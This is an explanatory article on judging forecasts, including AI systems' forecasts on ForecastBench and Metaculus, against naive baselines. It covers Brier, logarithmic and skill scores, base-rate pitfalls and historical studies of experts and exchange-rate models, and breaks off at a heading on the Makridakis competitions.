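# Testing whether forecasts by AI systems, and forecasts about AI, beat naive baselines

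## What is a naive baseline, and why compare a forecast with one?

A naive baseline is a forecast made by a fixed simple rule, with no judgment about the particular case. Two examples are "Tomorrow will be as warm as today" and "It rains here on three days in ten, so the chance of rain is 30%." Such rules take almost no effort to apply and many are surprisingly accurate, so a forecaster's accuracy is evidence of insight only where it exceeds theirs. Meteorologists have argued about this since the 1880s. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because language models, the systems behind chatbots, assign probabilities to outcomes in elections, prices and wars, and many people do the same for how fast AI itself will advance.

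### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast can be scored only if it has a stated probability or number, a date, and a rule that settles the outcome. "Tensions will probably rise" has none of these, so nobody can mark it right or wrong. Metaculus, a platform that collects and scores forecasts, ran a tournament for AI systems from January to April 2026. *FutureEval Spring Results* lists some typical questions, such as whether OpenAI would file a first registration statement for a stock-market listing before March 15, 2026, and what a gallon of regular gasoline would cost on average in the US in April 2026. The gasoline answer, taken from official energy statistics, was $4.103. Even carefully drafted questions can prove unusable, and Metaculus annulled 30 of the tournament's 327.

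### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the best-known score for probabilities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the probability the forecaster stated, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible forecaster scores 1. The original version, in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. Scores on that scale need halving before comparison with modern ones.

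The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is always 0 or negative, and higher is better.

| Stated probability | Brier if it happens | Brier if it does not | Log if it happens | Log if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
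| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores diverge at extreme probabilities. If a forecaster raises a probability from 99% to 99.9% and the event doesn't happen, the Brier penalty barely increases, but the logarithmic penalty rises by 2.3. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because it wants to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

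Under both scores, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. For the Brier score, suppose she believes the chance is q but states p. Her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so any exaggeration or hedging makes her expected score worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score with this property strictly proper and show that the logarithmic score also has it.

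Some sensible-looking scores reward dishonest forecasts. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* works through the most obvious example, a score equal to the probability that the forecaster gave to the right answer. Asked whether a fair die will show a six, a forecaster who honestly answers 17% averages 0.72 points over the six faces, while one who falsely answers 5% averages 0.80. Under the logarithmic score, the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54.

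A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability she gives. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated, but her forecast is the same on wet days as on dry ones.

### Why a low score means little by itself

Suppose a forecaster is asked about a list of possible events, such as coups or sudden resignations, and 5% of them happen. Answering 5% to every question scores (0.05 × 0.95²) + (0.95 × 0.05²) = 0.0475, where lower is better. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, score 0.081 on ForecastBench, a running test of human and AI forecasters. On these numbers alone, answering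 5% every time looks better than the superforecasters' work, even though it requires no knowledge of the individual events.

Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable, but quoting a score without its question list invites readers to compare them. If a fraction b of the events happen, forecasting b for every question earns a Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when half the events happen, 0.21 when 30% do and 0.0099 when 1% do. A score of 0.05 is therefore much better than this constant forecast when half the events happen, but worse when 1% do.

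In 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts, an episode recounted in *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996). Finley had been right 96.6% of the time over 2,803 forecasts. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that answering "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley did have some skill, though. Tornadoes occurred on 28 of the 100 occasions when he forecast them, compared with fewer than 2% of occasions overall. The percentage of correct forecasts had made him look more skilled than he was, but after Gilbert's comparison it made him look as if he had no skill at all.

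### The baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest

**Forecasting 50% on everything** uses no information, and is what people usually mean by "chance". It scores 0.25 on any list of yes-or-no questions. It is hard to beat only when outcomes are close to a coin toss, such as whether a share price will rise tomorrow. It is too easy to beat elsewhere, partly because people tend to write questions about things that then don't happen. In the spring 2026 tournament, 67% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions resolved No, so a constant answer of 33% would have scored better, at about 0.22.

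**The base rate** is the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. It is a strong baseline when there are many such cases and conditions are stable, and a weak one when precedents are few or people disagree about which ones to count. In 1950, Brier recommended it for forecasters who can't tell one occasion from another. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, while the actual forecasts scored about 0.095.

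Nobody knew the 30% base rate beforehand. A forecaster working from climate records might have said 20%, and would have scored 0.22. Studies that compute the base rate from the same outcomes they use to test forecasts therefore make the baseline too hard to beat, though only slightly in this case.

A **no-change** forecast is the last known value or, for a yes-or-no question, the outcome if things stay as they are. One ForecastBench question asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later, and the no-change answer is yes. The rule does well over short periods and with quantities that change slowly, but it does badly with anything that grows steadily and misses every turning point. Metaculus instructs its own AI forecasters to give the status quo extra weight because the world mostly changes slowly, so some of their accuracy may come from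 the no-change rule alone.

In **trend extrapolation**, the forecaster fits a curve to past data and extends it. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the best language models' scores on ForecastBench, which had been improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year. A straight line through the scores reached the superforecasters' level in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They used no theory of how language models work. Extrapolation is a strong baseline while growth is steady, but it can be badly wrong when the trend changes. The result also depends heavily on which curve the forecaster picks and how far back the data go.

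**The market price or crowd median.** In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays a dollar and sells for 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. A forecasting crowd also produces a probability, usually the median of its members' forecasts. Either one can reflect all the information the other baselines use, plus the news and the private judgment of many people. The crowd median on Metaculus, which gives recent forecasts more weight, has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. Metaculus attributes this to the median being less noisy, less biased and more often updated than most of the individual forecasts in it.

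Market prices have been hard to beat on ForecastBench. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11, 2026 scored worse than the market price they had been given. None beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, even though the price was out of date, since ForecastBench typically supplies it ten days before forecasts are due. Prices are a weaker guide where few people trade, and many important questions have no market.

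This order is only a rule of thumb. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that the participants' median forecast showed only weak signs of beating the no-change forecast and did not beat trend extrapolation. Simple rules work best on questions like many of these, which concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that kept moving slowly in the same direction.

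### Forecasts by AI and forecasts about AI

ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournament test forecasts made *by* AI systems, on subjects from gasoline prices to riots in the Philippines. The 2022 tournament tested people's forecasts *about* AI progress, among other subjects. The two kinds can overlap, since an AI system can forecast next year's AI benchmark results, but evidence about one is poor evidence about the other. They also call for different baselines. If traders are already betting on a question, an AI system's forecast can be compared with the market price. Forecasts of AI capabilities several years out often have no serious market to compare with, so the natural baseline is a continuation of the trend.

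Superforecasters are one of three groups of forecasters that recur in this literature. They are people selected for a top record in forecasting tournaments, first in a research programme called the Good Judgment Project. The Forecasting Research Institute noted in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that their record is of accuracy over short time horizons. That accuracy may not carry over to questions about 2100.

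Pro forecasters are people Metaculus pays to serve as a human benchmark. It selects them for their record on the platform and their history of explaining their reasoning clearly. Ten of them took part in spring 2026. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts.

Bots are automated forecasting systems, usually one or more language models with search tools and a fixed procedure. Metaculus's own bots are simple. They search the internet, answer the same prompt of about thirty lines five times, and submit a combination of the five answers. Outside entrants, many of them hobbyists, build more elaborate bots.

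Comparisons with human forecasters often use a group's combined forecast. ForecastBench uses the median forecast of its superforecasters, which is harder to beat than a typical member's forecast. In the 2022 tournament, the median was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation.

### Better than chance, better than a rule, as good as the best

People who write about AI forecasting often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that a system is better than chance, that it is better than a simple rule, and that it is as good as the best humans.

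Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six language models 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models had no search tools and saw only the question. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, the base rate, which ignores the content of every question, scored 0.216 (lower is better). The smallest model, Qwen 7B, scored 0.234, which is better than chance (0.25) but worse than the base rate. Four Claude models beat the base rate with scores between 0.183 and 0.192, an improvement that Li and colleagues consider marginal in practice. (A skill score expresses such an improvement as a share of the baseline's error.) The experiment included neither human forecasters nor market prices, so it doesn't show whether the Claude models were anywhere near the best humans.

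An AI system can match the best human forecasters without beating the simple rules. In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters failed to beat either the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation, so an AI system could have matched them without beating either rule. ForecastBench is a current example. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But in the August figures from Dominus, neither the leading AI system nor the superforecasters' median had clearly beaten the market price.

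## How is skill over a baseline calculated?

Skill is a forecaster's accuracy relative to a reference forecast. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian guide for weather forecasters, describes it as the gain in accuracy that comes purely from the "smarts" of the forecasting system. The standard formula can give a high score to someone who knows almost nothing and a negative score to someone whose forecasts are useful.

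### The skill score

For the Brier score, the formula is

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

where both scores cover the same questions. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who merely equals the baseline has 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill.

Suppose 20 of 100 questions resolve Yes. Answering 20% every time gets a Brier score of 0.16, and answering 50% gets 0.25. A forecaster who scores 0.12 has a skill of 1 − 0.12/0.16 = 0.25 against the base rate, and 1 − 0.12/0.25 = 0.52 against 50%. A skill score therefore means little without a stated baseline. In the results of Li and colleagues, Qwen 7B has a skill of 0.06 against 50% and −0.08 against the base rate. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.1, has a skill of 0.27 against 50% and 0.15 against the base rate.

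There is no natural zero point either. On the same 100 questions, someone who always answers 0% scores 0.20, and someone who picks probabilities at random between 0 and 1 averages 0.33, although neither knows anything. A forecaster who scores 0.18 therefore has negative skill against the base rate and positive skill against the other three rules. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) prove in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that such differences are unavoidable, because no proper score that simply averages over questions can give every constant forecast the same expected result. They suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best no-skill forecast, which for the Brier score is some constant probability.

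### Murphy's decomposition

A skill of 0.25 doesn't reveal what the forecaster did well. In 1973 Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, showed how to split a Brier score into three parts. The method sorts the questions by the probability that the forecaster stated:

Brier score = REL − RES + UNC

REL = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²

RES = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)²

UNC = ō(1 − ō)

Here nₖ is the number of questions on which she stated the probability pₖ, oₖ is the share of those questions that resolved Yes, and ō is the share of all N questions that did. REL (reliability) measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. RES (resolution) measures how well she separated likely events from unlikely ones, and higher is better. UNC (uncertainty) depends only on the outcomes and equals the Brier score of the base rate. Her skill against the base rate is therefore (RES − REL)/UNC.

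Suppose the forecaster in the example sorted her 100 questions into two piles. In the pile of 80, 8 resolved Yes (10%), and in the pile of 20, 12 did (60%). Her score depends on the probabilities she attaches to the piles:

| Forecast for the 80 | Forecast for the 20 | REL | RES | UNC | Brier | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 10% | 60% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
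| 10% | 90% | 0.018 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.138 | 0.14 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

The forecasts in the last three rows sort the questions identically, so the drop in skill from 0.25 to zero is due to overconfidence alone. Anyone who noticed that the events she gives a 100% chance happen only 60% of the time could restate her forecasts and recover all of the lost skill.

*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the repair usually improves the score less than the decomposition suggests, because the frequency of Yes answers in each pile is partly luck. If someone deals these 100 questions at random into ten piles of ten, some piles will contain more Yes answers than others, and the resolution will average about 0.015 even though the grouping is unrelated to the answers.

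If nobody could have sorted the questions better than this, the highest possible skill was 0.25. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects to skill scores partly because they express a gain as a share of the gain from perfect foresight. Perfect foresight is usually unattainable, so skill scores can make it look as if there is room for improvement where there is none.

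### Forecasts of quantities

When the answer is a number, such as a price, the usual baseline is the no-change forecast. The obvious measure is the forecaster's absolute error divided by the no-change forecast's absolute error. But sometimes the quantity doesn't move at all, and then the ratio is infinite. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, ran into infinite and undefined values like this in quite ordinary data, including Disney's monthly stock returns and the sales of a lubricant. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error, which divides by the typical size of past changes instead:

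Scaled error = forecaster's mean absolute error / mean absolute error of one-step no-change forecasts in the past data

Suppose a quantity has had the values 100, 104, 101, 106 and 108. It moved by 4, 3, 5 and 2, so no-change forecasts missed by 3.5 on average. A forecaster now predicts 110. If the next value is 112, she misses by 2, for a scaled error of 2/3.5 = 0.57, while the no-change forecast misses by 4, for a scaled error of 1.14. If the next value is 108, the no-change forecast is right and the simple ratio is infinite, but her scaled error is still 0.57.

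The scaled error's denominator comes from forecasts one step ahead. Forecasts twelve steps ahead generally miss by more, so a scaled error above 1 at that distance doesn't show that the forecaster did worse than the no-change forecast. Testing that requires comparing the forecaster's scaled error with the no-change forecast's scaled error, both at twelve steps ahead.

Some forecasters give a whole range of values with probabilities. The standard score for these is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every threshold y, it takes the Brier score of the forecast that the quantity will be y or less, and then adds these up:

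CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

F(y) is the probability the forecaster gave to values up to y, x is the outcome, and 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 if y is at least x and 0 otherwise. In this form, lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the CRPS is in the same unit as the quantity being forecast and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. A no-change forecast can therefore be compared directly with a forecast that gives a full probability distribution.

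On the Metaculus gasoline question, where the answer was $4.10 to the nearest cent, a single forecast of $4.00 would have scored 10 cents. A forecast that gave even chances to $4.00 and $4.20 would have scored 5 cents, since the squared error is 0.25 at every threshold across those 20 cents. A bell curve centred on $4.00 with a standard deviation of 10 cents would have scored 6 cents, because it gave some probability to values near the outcome. Skill is calculated as before, so if the no-change forecast had missed by 20 cents, the forecast with even chances would have a skill of 1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

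### Base rates from hindsight, and pooled base rates

The 20% base rate in the example above, like Brier's 30% for rain, is calculated from the outcomes being forecast. A constant forecast of b scores ō(1 − ō) + (b − ō)², where ō is the base rate in those outcomes. Someone who always forecast 33%, based on an earlier record, would have scored 0.177 instead of 0.16. Measured against that baseline, the forecaster who scored 0.12 would have a skill of 0.32 instead of 0.25.

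Even when the underlying rate is stable, calculating the baseline's rate from the same outcomes it is scored on lowers its expected score by a fraction 1/N, where N is the number of questions. The reduction is 1% with 100 questions, which hardly matters, but 10% with ten. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, advise taking the rate from a long independent record or, if there isn't one, at least excluding the forecasts under test from the data used to calculate it.

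Their main subject is an error that usually works in the opposite direction and can be much larger. Suppose a test has 50 questions from a group in which 5% of events happen, such as sudden resignations, and 50 from a group in which 95% do, such as sports records surviving another month. A forecaster who knows only which group each question belongs to answers 5% or 95% and scores 0.0475. Always answering 50%, the pooled base rate, scores 0.25, so her skill over that baseline is 0.81. Her skill over each group's own base rate is zero, because those are the answers she gave.

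Hamill and Juras illustrate the point with two imaginary islands where the weather is unpredictable. Daily temperatures average α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecasts are for whether the temperature will be above zero. Each island's forecasts are random draws from its own climate. In simulations of 40,000 days, the pooled skill score was zero when the islands had the same climate and rose steadily as α increased. When α is about 1.64, the chances of a temperature above zero are 95% on one island and 5% on the other, as in the example above.

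Real forecasts show the same effect. Hamill and Juras calculated the equitable threat score, a measure of skill for yes-or-no predictions, for 25 winters of US rain forecasts. The score was about 0.415 over the whole country, but about 0.28 when they calculated it separately for six groups of places with similar rainfall and averaged the results.

The remedy is to give each group its own base rate, but there is more than one way to then combine the groups. Suppose a forecaster has a skill of 0.4 on 50 questions with a base rate of 50%, and no skill on 50 questions with a base rate of 5%. The average of the two skill scores is 0.2. Dividing her total error by the total error of the group base rates, and subtracting the result from 1, gives 0.34, because the questions with a 50% base rate have larger errors and make up most of both totals. The plain average is easier to interpret but can be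 erratic when groups are small. Hamill and Juras also recommend running the baseline's own forecasts through the whole procedure to confirm that their skill comes out at zero.

Li and colleagues calculated a single base rate from the outcomes across nine domains, from weather to sports. If some domains resolve Yes more often than others, pooling them makes the base rate easier to beat. Some of the Claude models' small advantage could therefore come from knowing which kinds of question usually resolve No.

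### Problems with ratios

A skill score becomes unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect. Suppose none of 50 rare events happens. A baseline forecast of 1% for each event gets a Brier score of 0.0001, and a forecaster who said 3% gets 0.0009, so her skill is −8 even though the two Brier scores differ by only 0.0008. If she has a skill of 0.5 on each of nine other sets of questions, her average over all ten is still −0.35.

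Small samples cause a milder version of the same problem. Wheatcroft considers two equally good forecasters with normally distributed errors, and uses one as the baseline for the other. The true skill is zero, but the expected skill score for mean squared error over N forecasts is −2/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.02 for 100. When the baseline has a lucky run, the denominator shrinks and the ratio rises sharply, and unlucky runs don't fully offset this. The plain difference between the two scores doesn't have this bias, and Wheatcroft prefers it.

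Skill scores can reward dishonesty too, even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose a tournament's organisers calculate a skill score for each question and average them. A forecaster believes the chance of an event is 20%, and the baseline is also 20%. If she forecasts 20%, her skill is zero. If she forecasts 1.5%, her skill is 0.99 when the event doesn't happen and −0.52 when it does, which averages 0.69 given her 20% belief. She can do this on every question even if she knows only the base rate.

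Dividing the forecaster's total error by the baseline's total error, as the formula at the start does, removes most of this incentive. Gneiting and Raftery cite a proof by Murphy that the benefit of shading forecasts becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. According to Jolliffe and Stephenson, the benefit disappears if the baseline's score comes from separate data, because the formula then only divides the forecaster's Brier score by a constant.

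### Beating a baseline and adding to it

A forecaster can lose to a baseline and still know something that would improve it. Economists look for this with an encompassing test, which finds the best weighted mix of the two forecasts:

Mix = (1 − w) × baseline + w × forecast

If the best w is zero, the baseline "encompasses" the forecast, meaning that the forecast has nothing useful to add. If the best w is positive, it does. In the example below, four groups of 25 questions have different outcomes:

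| Questions | Resolved Yes | Baseline | Forecaster | Mix with w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 80% | 70% | 77% |
| 25 | 15 | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| 25 | 10 | 20% | 70% | 35% |
| 25 | 0 | 20% | 30% | 23% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.16** | **0.21** | **0.148** |

The forecaster's skill against the baseline is 1 − 0.21/0.16 = −0.31, so anyone choosing between the two should choose the baseline. But the mix of the two is better than either, because her forecasts distinguish between two groups of events that the baseline puts at 80% alike: one in which all the events happen and one in which 60% do.

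The best weight is w = (B − C)/(B + F − 2C), where B is the baseline's Brier score, F is the forecaster's, and C is the average product of their errors on the same question. Here C is 0.12, so w is 0.04/0.13, or about 0.31. The weight is positive whenever C is smaller than B. Someone who copies the baseline and adds random noise has a C equal to B on average, so her weight is zero. Anyone who beats the baseline gets a positive weight, and so can a forecaster who doesn't beat it, as the table shows.

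A positive weight doesn't always come from new information, either. If a market price is too cautious, someone who simply exaggerates it will earn one. A regression can allow for this:

Log-odds of Yes = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of baseline + β₂ × log-odds of forecast

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The coefficients β₀ and β₁ correct the baseline for bias and excessive caution, so β₂ measures what the forecast adds.

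Estimates of β₂ are very imprecise with realistic amounts of data. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, a group that develops forecasting systems, estimated β₂ for hundreds of AI entries on ForecastBench. When the group ranked the entries separately on two random halves of the questions, the rankings by β₂ had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. Many forecasts are also close to the market price, which leaves the regression little basis for separating the forecast's contribution from the price's.

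Vaticinus Research prefers to measure how much the forecast improves the regression's average logarithmic score, and to report this only for groups of forecasters. That measure is biased upwards, because adding any variable to a regression improves its fit to the data used to fit it. Even a forecast that is pure noise has an expected gain of 1/(2N), where N is the number of questions. This bias is 0.002 for a language model that answers 250 questions and 0.018 for a human who answers 28, so an uncorrected comparison would favour the human. Fitting the regression on half the questions and scoring it on the other half avoids the bias, if there are enough questions to split. A significance test is then needed to judge whether the remaining gain could be luck.

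### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

People and bots rarely answer exactly the same questions, and a forecaster with easier questions will have a better Brier score. The simplest solution is to average the difference between two forecasters' scores over only the questions both answered. Li and colleagues compared their models this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of those models, had usable answers to only 1,152 of about 1,500 later questions, so its overall score didn't cover the same questions as the others'.

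Pairing also makes comparisons more precise, because a surprising outcome raises both forecasters' errors, and most of that increase cancels out when one error is subtracted from the other. Squared errors on the same later question had an average correlation of 0.62 between these models. If two forecasters' errors vary equally, that correlation cuts the variance of the difference by 62%, so 1,500 shared questions give as precise a comparison as about 3,900 questions each on separate lists. But pairing discards every question that only one of them answered, and in a large tournament two forecasters may have no questions in common.

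A peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. Metaculus takes the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, subtracts the average of the other forecasters' logarithms, and multiplies by 100. If three people gave the outcome 80%, 60% and 50%, their peer scores are about 38, −5 and −33. Peer scores on every question add up to zero, so nobody gains by picking easy questions. But forecasters can still gain by picking questions on which their rivals are weak, and the same peer score takes more skill to earn against Pro forecasters than against casual users.

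Difficulty adjustment uses all the answers at once. It fits a model in which each score is the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect:

Score of forecaster f on question i = average + αf + γi + noise

The question effect γi captures how hard question i was for everyone, and the forecaster effects αf give the ranking. Suppose Ann answers only a set of easy questions and scores 0.08 (lower is better), while Ben answers only a set of hard ones and scores 0.20. Cara answers both sets and scores 0.06 on the easy one and 0.24 on the hard one. Ann is 0.02 worse than Cara, and Ben is 0.04 better than her. The model therefore puts Ben 0.06 ahead of Ann, though his raw score is much worse and they answered none of the same questions.

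This works only if somebody like Cara links the two sets. It also assumes that a forecaster's advantage is the same on every question, which is doubtful. In Li and colleagues' data, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 had nearly equal scores on weather questions (0.123 and 0.129) but very different ones on geopolitics (0.102 and 0.229). There were only 34 geopolitics questions, so some of that gap may be due to chance. If the gap is real, Opus 4.6's place in an adjusted ranking would depend on how many of the questions were about geopolitics.

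When all forecasters answer the same questions, ranking them by the market's Brier score minus their own gives the same order as ranking them by their Brier scores alone. With a market score of 0.07, for example, forecasters who score 0.10, 0.12 and 0.13 have margins of −0.03, −0.05 and −0.06. Dividing by the market's score preserves the order too. The margin shows whether each forecaster beat the market, but ranking by it gives no more information about who adds most to the market price than ranking by Brier score does.

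In ForecastBench's July 2024 round, for example, Vaticinus Research found that the market price had a Brier score of 0.069 and that all 130 AI entries did worse. The entry with the best Brier score, a version of GPT-4o whose prompt included the market price, also trailed the market by the least.

When forecasters answered different questions, subtracting the market's score does change the ranking, because the market's average score differs between their sets of questions. The subtraction roughly adjusts for difficulty, using the market's error on each question as a proxy for how hard it was. Among the 23 superforecasters who answered at least 20 market questions in that round, the ranking by margin had a correlation of only 0.36 with the ranking by Brier score. But if the model includes question effects, they absorb everything about a question that is the same for all forecasters, including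 the market's score, so the two rankings become identical.

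## How often did experts and complex models beat simple rules before language models?

Before language models, experts and complex models often lost to simple rules and rarely beat them by much. Weather forecasting is the main exception.

### Political experts

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to forecast events in those fields. The study, which he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), ran for almost 20 years. A typical question was whether a government would lose, retain or strengthen its position at the next election. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10. They made about 28,000 predictions, or 82,361 if each rating is counted separately.

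The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than rules that predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Statistical models that forecast each quantity from past data beat the experts by a wide margin. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, concludes that experts who knew the base rates should have predicted the most common outcome.

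The average combines results from two kinds of expert. "Hedgehogs" applied one big idea to everything and lost even to random guessing. "Foxes", who drew on many sources and changed their minds more readily, beat random guessing and sometimes beat extrapolation, though not by much.

The economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock was too hard on the experts. Random guessing does look better than it should when someone has already narrowed the options to three plausible ones, and the experts would have beaten it comfortably on easier questions. But Tetlock tested the extrapolation rules on the same questions, so this objection doesn't explain why the experts did worse than the rules.

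### Superforecasters

In his next project, Tetlock looked for people who could do better. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group forecast hundreds of geopolitical events. Most questions were about events between a month and a year away. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

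After each year the project picked roughly the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. Tetlock and Gardner (2015) report in *Superforecasting* that about 70% of superforecasters kept that rank the following year. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have. The 70% figure probably overstates how much of the advantage was individual talent, because superforecasters could now share information with each other.

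*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* reports that the project's best method of combining forecasts had a 30% advantage over a prediction market in which professional intelligence analysts traded. The best-known claim about the project misstates this result as superforecasters beating the analysts by 30%. When the project's own forecasters used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, so much of the gap may come from how the two groups' forecasts were combined.

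Comparisons with analysts, rival teams and a control group don't show how much the superforecasters improved on a naive baseline. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would lie between 10% and 90%. That left out the near-certainties on which a no-change forecast does best.

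The advantage also shrank as people forecast further ahead. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said that superforecasters looking 400 days ahead could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't about as well as ordinary forecasters looking 80 days ahead. The tournament didn't test forecasts much further ahead than that. In his earlier research, he said, hardly anyone forecasting five years ahead did appreciably better than chance, and those who did were no better than simple extrapolation.

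### Exchange rates

Economists had the same problem with formal models. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested whether the leading theories of exchange rates, along with several purely statistical models, could beat a no-change forecast. The theories explained the dollar's value by money supplies, incomes, interest rates, expected inflation and trade balances.

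They fitted each model to monthly data from March 1973, forecast the rate up to twelve months ahead, then added another month of data and repeated the process until June 1981. They gave the economic models an unfair advantage by supplying the actual future values of interest rates and incomes, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

None of the main versions had a smaller error than the no-change forecast at any forecast horizon. The table shows results for one variant, which used price levels instead of money supplies. The errors are root mean square errors (the square root of the average squared error) and are approximately percentages.

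| Exchange rate | No-change, 1 month | Three economic models, 1 month | No-change, 12 months | Three economic models, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 3.17 | 3.31–3.78 | 12.98 | 15.25–17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 3.70 | 3.70–4.42 | 18.31 | 20.55–21.80 |
| Dollar/pound | 2.56 | 2.57–2.94 | 9.96 | 12.28–14.77 |
| Dollar against a basket | 1.99 | 2.18–2.48 | 8.65 | 9.45–10.48 |

A few other variants beat the no-change forecast for a particular currency and time horizon, but none did so consistently. A weighted mix of all seven forecasts never beat the no-change forecast alone. Some pairs did, but none for more than one exchange rate. The no-change forecast was not accurate either, missing the yen by 18% at twelve months.

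Forty years of later research have weakened this result but not overturned it. Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange rate predictability*, collected 8,413 published comparisons and found that the models' errors were on average 4.2% larger than those of the no-change forecast. More elaborate methods tended to do worse. Nonlinear models had errors about 5% larger, relative to no-change, than otherwise similar linear ones.

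Jackson and Magkonis found that linear models based on purchasing power parity could beat a forecast of no change. Purchasing power parity is the theory that exchange rates drift towards the level at which goods cost the same in both countries. Rossi (2013), in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, was less optimistic about models based on this theory for forecasts less than two or three years ahead. She found that other predictors worked for some countries and periods, but none worked across all of them.

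In *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, Engel and Wu (2024) argue that the theories began to work once central banks committed to controlling inflation. From 1999 to 2023, their model accounted for 25% to 40% of the variation in monthly changes in the dollar's value against seven currencies. But it explains each month's change with interest rates and financial stress in the same month, which a forecaster wouldn't know yet. They also compare the model with a no-change forecast using the Clark–West test, which allows for the noise in a model's estimates. A model can pass that test even if its forecasts have larger errors than the no-change forecast.

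Some apparent successes come from choosing the wrong no-change forecast. A researcher predicting next month's average exchange rate might use this month's average as the baseline, but the latest daily rate is more up to date. If daily movements are random, the latest rate's expected squared error is about half that of the monthly average. Someone who copies the latest rate would therefore have a skill of nearly 0.5 against the monthly average without being able to predict how the rate will move.

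*Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a paper from Australia's central bank, shows that this happens in practice. Models that used daily or end-of-month data to forecast ordinary two-currency rates almost always beat the monthly average, but there was little evidence that they beat the latest rate. The models did better on rates measured against a basket of currencies, which they could predict for up to half of the countries. The same mistake is possible with the Metaculus question about the average price of gasoline in April 2026, where the right no-change forecast is the latest price, not the average for March.

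### The Makridakis competitions

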